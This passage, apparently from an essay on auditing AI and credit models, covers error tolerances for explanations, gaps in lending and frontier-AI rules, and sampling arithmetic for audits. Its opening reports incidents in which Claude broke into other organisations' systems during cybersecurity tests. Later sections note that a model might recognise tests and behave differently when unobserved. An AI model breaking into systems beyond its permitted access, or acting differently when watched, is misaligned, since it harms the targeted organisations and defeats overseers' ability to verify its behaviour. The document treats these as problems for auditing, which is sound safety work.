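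Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident, although it was a search of transcripts and did not use explanations of the model's internals. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had unintended internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

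Anthropic then ran a much broader scan of about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is better evidence than the original scan gave, but finding four out of four incidents is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47% at 95% confidence. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, with the same mistaken internet connection, so a different kind of incident might be harder to detect.

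Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not give a good estimate of the scan's detection rate either. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, up to about 470,000 of the rest could still contain one. Adding a few hundred invented incidents to the transcripts would give a much better estimate, but only for the kinds of incident that somebody had thought to invent.

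## What error guarantee to demand

When an audit finds nothing wrong, the auditor should report how large a problem the method could have missed. European and US rules require many lenders to explain their decisions and some AI developers to hire auditors. But none of the rules described here limits how wrong an explanation may be, so a regulator or auditor who wants such a limit has to write it.

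### What current rules require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 86 entitles people significantly affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Article 15 requires the system's maker to declare the accuracy of its output, such as how well it predicts default. But a model could predict default very well while the explanation sent to an applicant named the wrong feature, and none of the three articles sets a limit on errors in the explanation.

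In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretations, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. According to a footnote in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), explanations computed for a finished model only approximate it, and lenders must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy. The footnote gave no figure for the accuracy required. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not change the regulation's requirement for accurate reasons.

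That demand implies an error tolerance but doesn't state it. Suppose a lender reports the four features with the largest Shapley values, and the exact values of the fourth and fifth are 0.06 and 0.05. To be sure of choosing the right one, the lender needs every estimate to be within 0.005 of the exact value. With 20 features and 95% confidence, the sampling bound requires about 535,000 orders, which takes ten times as many model runs as exact calculation. The lender could avoid the problem by reporting both features. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), Regulation B doesn't require a set number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

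Regulation B also leaves the baseline open. The official interpretations accept various ways of finding the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, these differences are the exact Shapley values. Another accepted method compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In this made-up example, the two methods give different answers:

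| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Employment | 15 | 30 | 29 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant falls 20 points short on credit history and 15 on employment, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with people who just passed, the shortfalls are 8 on credit history and 14 on employment, so employment is the main reason. Both calculations are exact, and a lender could choose whichever it preferred.

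The rules for frontier developers cover audits but not explanations. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and report the audit's methodology, any material deviations, and whether the developer has substantially complied. Neither California nor New York requires these annual audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

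The Illinois audit provisions could help enforce a numerical error tolerance, although they mention neither explanations nor such a tolerance. They require the auditor to check that the developer complies with its own published safety framework. If a developer promised in that framework to rely on explanations only when their error was within a stated limit, the auditor would have to check whether it had kept the promise.

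New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote it, requires large developers to describe in detail how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. These provisions set no standard for the evaluators' methods.

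The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's internal controls work. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies set no date for finishing the audits. The announced commitments don't specify how much explanation error is acceptable, but the companies could include a limit in the standards due in January.

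Regulators could also supply the missing detail. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* suggests guidance on the qualities lenders should look for in an explanation technique. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Explanation methods change faster than legislation, as *Five policy uses* describes, which is an argument against writing technical detail into law. A rule can avoid this problem by setting the permitted error and leaving the choice of estimation method open.

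### What the guarantee should specify

#### The quantity and the tolerance

The guarantee should specify the exact quantity being estimated, including the baseline. Otherwise, the owner can change the baseline after seeing the results, as the scorecard lender could. For a language model, the quantity might be the effect of patching one component, averaged over a published set of prompt pairs.

The tolerance should be in the units of the decision. Many credit models work internally in log-odds, and a tolerance of 0.2 on that scale allows the predicted risk to move from 50% to 55% for one applicant but only from 2.0% to 2.4% for another. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, the tolerance should be stated as a change in predicted risk.

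The auditor can then choose the tolerance by counting applicants near the cut-off. Suppose 8% of applicants score within 0.05 of the cut-off and 1.5% score within 0.01. An unnoticed effect that moved scores by up to 0.05 could change at most 8% of decisions, and one that moved them by up to 0.01 could change at most 1.5%. Without this count, the auditor could choose a tolerance that looks strict but still allows thousands of wrong refusals.

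#### Features and cases covered

The stated confidence should apply to all the features at once. If each of 20 estimates has a 5% chance of missing the tolerance, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 64%. An auditor looking for an unexpected proxy reads all 20 estimates, so 95% confidence in each is not enough. A guarantee that covers all 20 together needs only about 1.8 times as many orders.

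The guarantee should also limit how large an effect the explanation can miss. A list of the ten most important features doesn't bound the influence of the eleventh. With a tolerance of 0.02, an auditor should report a feature estimated at zero as having an effect of "at most 0.02" rather than "no effect". Fifteen features with values of 0.02 each would together contribute 0.30, so an auditor who suspects that several inputs jointly act as a proxy should group them as one feature in every ordering and bound their combined effect.

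If interactions between a language model's components are small, the random-subset test by Kramár and colleagues gives an upper bound. In the earlier example with 10,000 components, that bound was 0.19. If the output measure is the log-probability of a dangerous answer, an effect of that size raises the answer's probability by about a fifth. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the answer was to begin with.

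A guarantee that does not define its population can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of a lender's applicants live in rural areas, and postcode has a large effect on the decisions for 40% of them. That is 0.8% of all applicants, so the lender could truthfully claim that postcode has a large effect on fewer than 1% of decisions. A random sample of 300 decisions would include only about six rural applicants. An auditor concerned about rural applicants needs a separate sample of them and a separate claim about them.

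#### Choices and honesty

The auditor should fix the settings before the audit, including the baseline, the number of decisions to sample, the source of random numbers, the pass mark and what happens after a failure. Suppose exactly 1% of a lender's decisions break a limit. A random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A lender that could draw ten samples and report the best one would have about a 40% chance of reporting a sample with no violations.

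Finally, the guarantee should include its assumptions about the owner's honesty, so that readers do not mistake a bound on sampling error for protection against fraud. At a minimum, it usually assumes that the model answering the auditor's queries is the one used for real decisions. If the auditor is unwilling to assume this, the owner may have to provide a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full zero-knowledge proofs best suited to audits on demand, because lighter methods cannot offer the same confidentiality and integrity there.

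### Testing 300 lending decisions

Suppose a lender's model has 20 inputs, including age, which US law allows some credit models to use within limits. The lender claims that age moves the predicted risk of default by less than 0.05, up or down, in all but 1% of the past year's decisions. "Moves" here means age's Shapley value, with reference applicants drawn at random from everyone who applied that year. The auditor tests the claim as follows:

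1. Draw 300 of the year's decisions at random.
2. Estimate the Shapley values for each decision to within 0.02.
3. Accept the claim only if age's estimate is below 0.03 in size for all 300.

The margin in step 3 allows for estimation error. If the estimate is below 0.03 and off by at most 0.02, the true value is below 0.05.

The test can wrongly accept the claim in two ways. The sample may happen to contain no decisions that break the limit. If at least 1% of all decisions do, the chance of this is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. Financial auditors use the same reasoning in what they call discovery sampling. The other possibility is that an estimate misses the tolerance. The auditor allows a total risk of 5% for this, spread over 20 features and 300 decisions, and the sampling bound gives

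$$M=\frac{2\ln(2\times20\times300/0.05)}{0.02^2}\approx 62{,}000$$

orders per decision. Adding the two risks leaves 90% confidence in the claim.

Estimating all 20 features this way takes about 1.24 million model runs per decision. With a single fixed reference applicant, exact calculation would take 1.05 million and remove the estimation risk. Sampling needs less computation here because the auditor can draw a new reference applicant for each order, whereas exact calculation has to repeat those runs for every applicant in the reference population.

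#### Reducing the cost

The claim is only about age, so each order needs two model runs instead of 20, and the bound has to cover only 300 estimates instead of 6,000. Together, these changes reduce the total number of runs by a factor of about 13.

A sharper calculation cuts the number of orders much further. A lender that breaks the limit in 1% of decisions passes only if every such decision in the sample gets an estimate below 0.03. Suppose the auditor uses just enough orders that a decision over the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting such an estimate. Each sampled decision then passes with a probability of at most $0.99+0.01\times0.05=0.9905$. The chance that all 314 pass is under 5%, so the auditor has 95% confidence overall. However, many of the 314 individual scores may be outside the tolerance, so the auditor can report only whether the lender passed.

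The test that requires the least computation changes the applicant's age directly and nothing else. The table is based on an auditor trying 50 other ages for each applicant, with each model run taking a thousandth of a second.

| Test | Orders per decision | Total model runs | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 features, 300 decisions | 62,000 | 372 million | 4.3 days | 90% |
| Age only, 300 decisions | 47,000 | 28 million | 7.8 hours | 90% |
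| Age only, pass or fail, 314 decisions | 15,000 | 9.4 million | 2.6 hours | 95% |
| Direct change of age, 300 decisions | none | 15,300 | 15 seconds | 95% |

The direct test has no estimation error, so the auditor can use the full limit of 0.05 as the pass mark. But it measures something different from the Shapley value. In the three-feature credit example, changing postcode moved the output by 0.20, while postcode's Shapley value was 0.10. The direct test is better as well as faster if the lender claims that a different age would barely have changed the applicant's score, but the auditor needs the Shapley value if the claim is about age's share of the difference between this applicant and others.

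Neither test finds proxies for age. Years of credit history could carry most of the same information, and both tests count its effect separately from that of age. Both can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for such a person may mean little.

#### Avoiding unfair failures

The test can also fail a model that meets the limit. Suppose only one decision in 1,000 produces an estimate of 0.03 or more. The lender is well within the 1% allowance but would still fail a zero-failure test on 300 decisions about 26% of the time. If the auditor instead tests 473 decisions and allows one failure, the risk from sampling decisions is still just under 5%, and this lender would fail only about 8% of the time. The auditor must choose the test in advance, because adding decisions after the first failure would give a bad lender a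 second chance to pass.

The auditor can also compare the lender's answers with the 300 recorded decisions. This check has about a 95% chance of exposing a substitute model that decides 1% of cases differently. It catches only careless substitution, however, so the auditor should keep the assumption that the lender is honest in the report.

### Should audits rely on explanations at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. For predicting reoffending, a short list of rules about age and criminal history was about as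 accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

This argument is strong for credit. With a simple scorecard, an auditor can read off how many points each input contributes. Lenders reply that more complex models could let them lend to people whom traditional models assess poorly, and FinRegLab estimates that there are millions of such people. That possibility is a reason to compare the models rather than assume the complex one is better. One of Rudin's proposals would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A lender that could not show a worthwhile gain would then have little justification for using a model that needs approximate explanations. Her argument helps much less with frontier models, because nobody has built a readable model with comparable abilities.

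Another view is that auditors should use approximations only to find leads and should confirm each lead by experiment. Nanda proposed attribution patching for this purpose. *Five policy uses* finds that exploratory evidence also suited the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which encouraged independent teams to challenge a bank's models. On this view, the only harm from a misleading lead is a wasted experiment.

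Leads are enough for an investigator who needs to prove that one lender used one forbidden feature, but not for a developer writing a safety case, who has to argue that something dangerous is absent. An auditor who followed 20 leads and confirmed two problems knows little about the places no lead pointed to. Treating the other 18 leads as reassurance would mean using the explanation as evidence of safety, which this approach was meant to avoid.

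Statistical bounds can support a claim of absence, as in the lending example. But a precise figure may give readers too much confidence, because it covers only the error in the estimate. For example, a lender could report a tolerance of 0.001 against a badly chosen baseline. Fixing the quantity, baseline and settings in advance removes much of this risk, but only if someone other than the owner chooses them. The bounds are also weaker for gradient estimates inside language models, where they depend on measurements and assumptions about how components interact.

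Some auditors would instead rely mainly on behavioural tests, which measure what a model does without requiring anyone to explain it. In *AuditBench*, the three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. METR also based its agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly on the models' limited capabilities. A lender can run a behavioural test by changing the applicant's age and running the model again, which takes less computation than the Shapley estimate and gives more confidence in the result.

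Behavioural tests also have limits when the dangerous behaviour is rare. It takes about three million random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in a million is dangerous. At that rate, a service answering a billion requests a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous responses daily. Even three million clean results would be little evidence of how the model behaves with customers if it had detected that it was being tested.

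Explanations cannot yet rule out that a model recognises when it is being tested, because nobody has a good estimate of how often explanations miss this in frontier models. Behavioural tests therefore remain the stronger evidence about what these models can do. Evidence that the models would behave the same way outside a test is weaker, whichever method the auditor uses.

### Recording doubt in a safety case

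Safety engineers often set out an argument as a tree, with a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such trees, has separate symbols for assumptions and for the context in which a claim holds. A reviewer can see which claims would lose support if an assumption proved false.

Some methods also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, asks the writers to investigate each defeater and record any they cannot resolve as a residual doubt. They must then judge how serious the consequences could be. The lending claim about age would have at least five defeaters:

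| Reason the claim could be false or misleading | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The sample missed the decisions that break the limit | Probability of at most 5% |
| An estimate was wrong by more than 0.02 | Probability of at most 5% |
| A different model answered the queries | Assumption, with the comparison against recorded decisions as partial support |
| Later applicants differ from those tested | Limit of scope, with a date or event that triggers a new test |
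| Another input acts as a proxy for age | Outside this claim, so it needs a separate claim and test |

The auditor can add the two probabilities to get the 90% confidence of the basic test. The other three have no measured probability. Leaving them out of the total is reasonable only if the safety case lists them beside it, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

A 90% confidence level also doesn't mean that the claim has a 90% probability of being true. Suppose one lender in five breaks the limit, that these lenders pass the audit 10% of the time, and that the others pass 90% of the time. Out of 100 lenders, 2 would pass wrongly and 72 rightly, so about 2.7% of the passes would be wrong. If four lenders in five broke the limit, 8 would pass wrongly and 18 rightly, so about 31% of the passes would be wrong. Anyone who turns a confidence level into a probability in a safety case therefore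 has to state and defend an assumption about how common violations are.

Even a small chance that an explanation is wrong can account for most of the estimated risk of a catastrophe. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the developer had to keep the annual risk of a disaster below one in ten million. Suppose an explanation indicates that a model has no dangerous mechanism, but there is a 1% chance that the explanation is wrong. If the annual risk would be one in 10,000 when the explanation is wrong, that 1% chance alone contributes an annual risk of one in a million, ten times the limit. Reducing the explanation's numerical error would help only if it also reduced the 1% chance.

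The developer could add a safeguard that stops 99% of disasters. This would reduce the contribution to one in 100 million, but only if the safeguard were just as effective when the explanation was wrong. If both relied on the assumption that the model did not recognise it was being tested, they could fail together. The safety case should therefore record that assumption under both pieces of evidence, and the developer should not multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.
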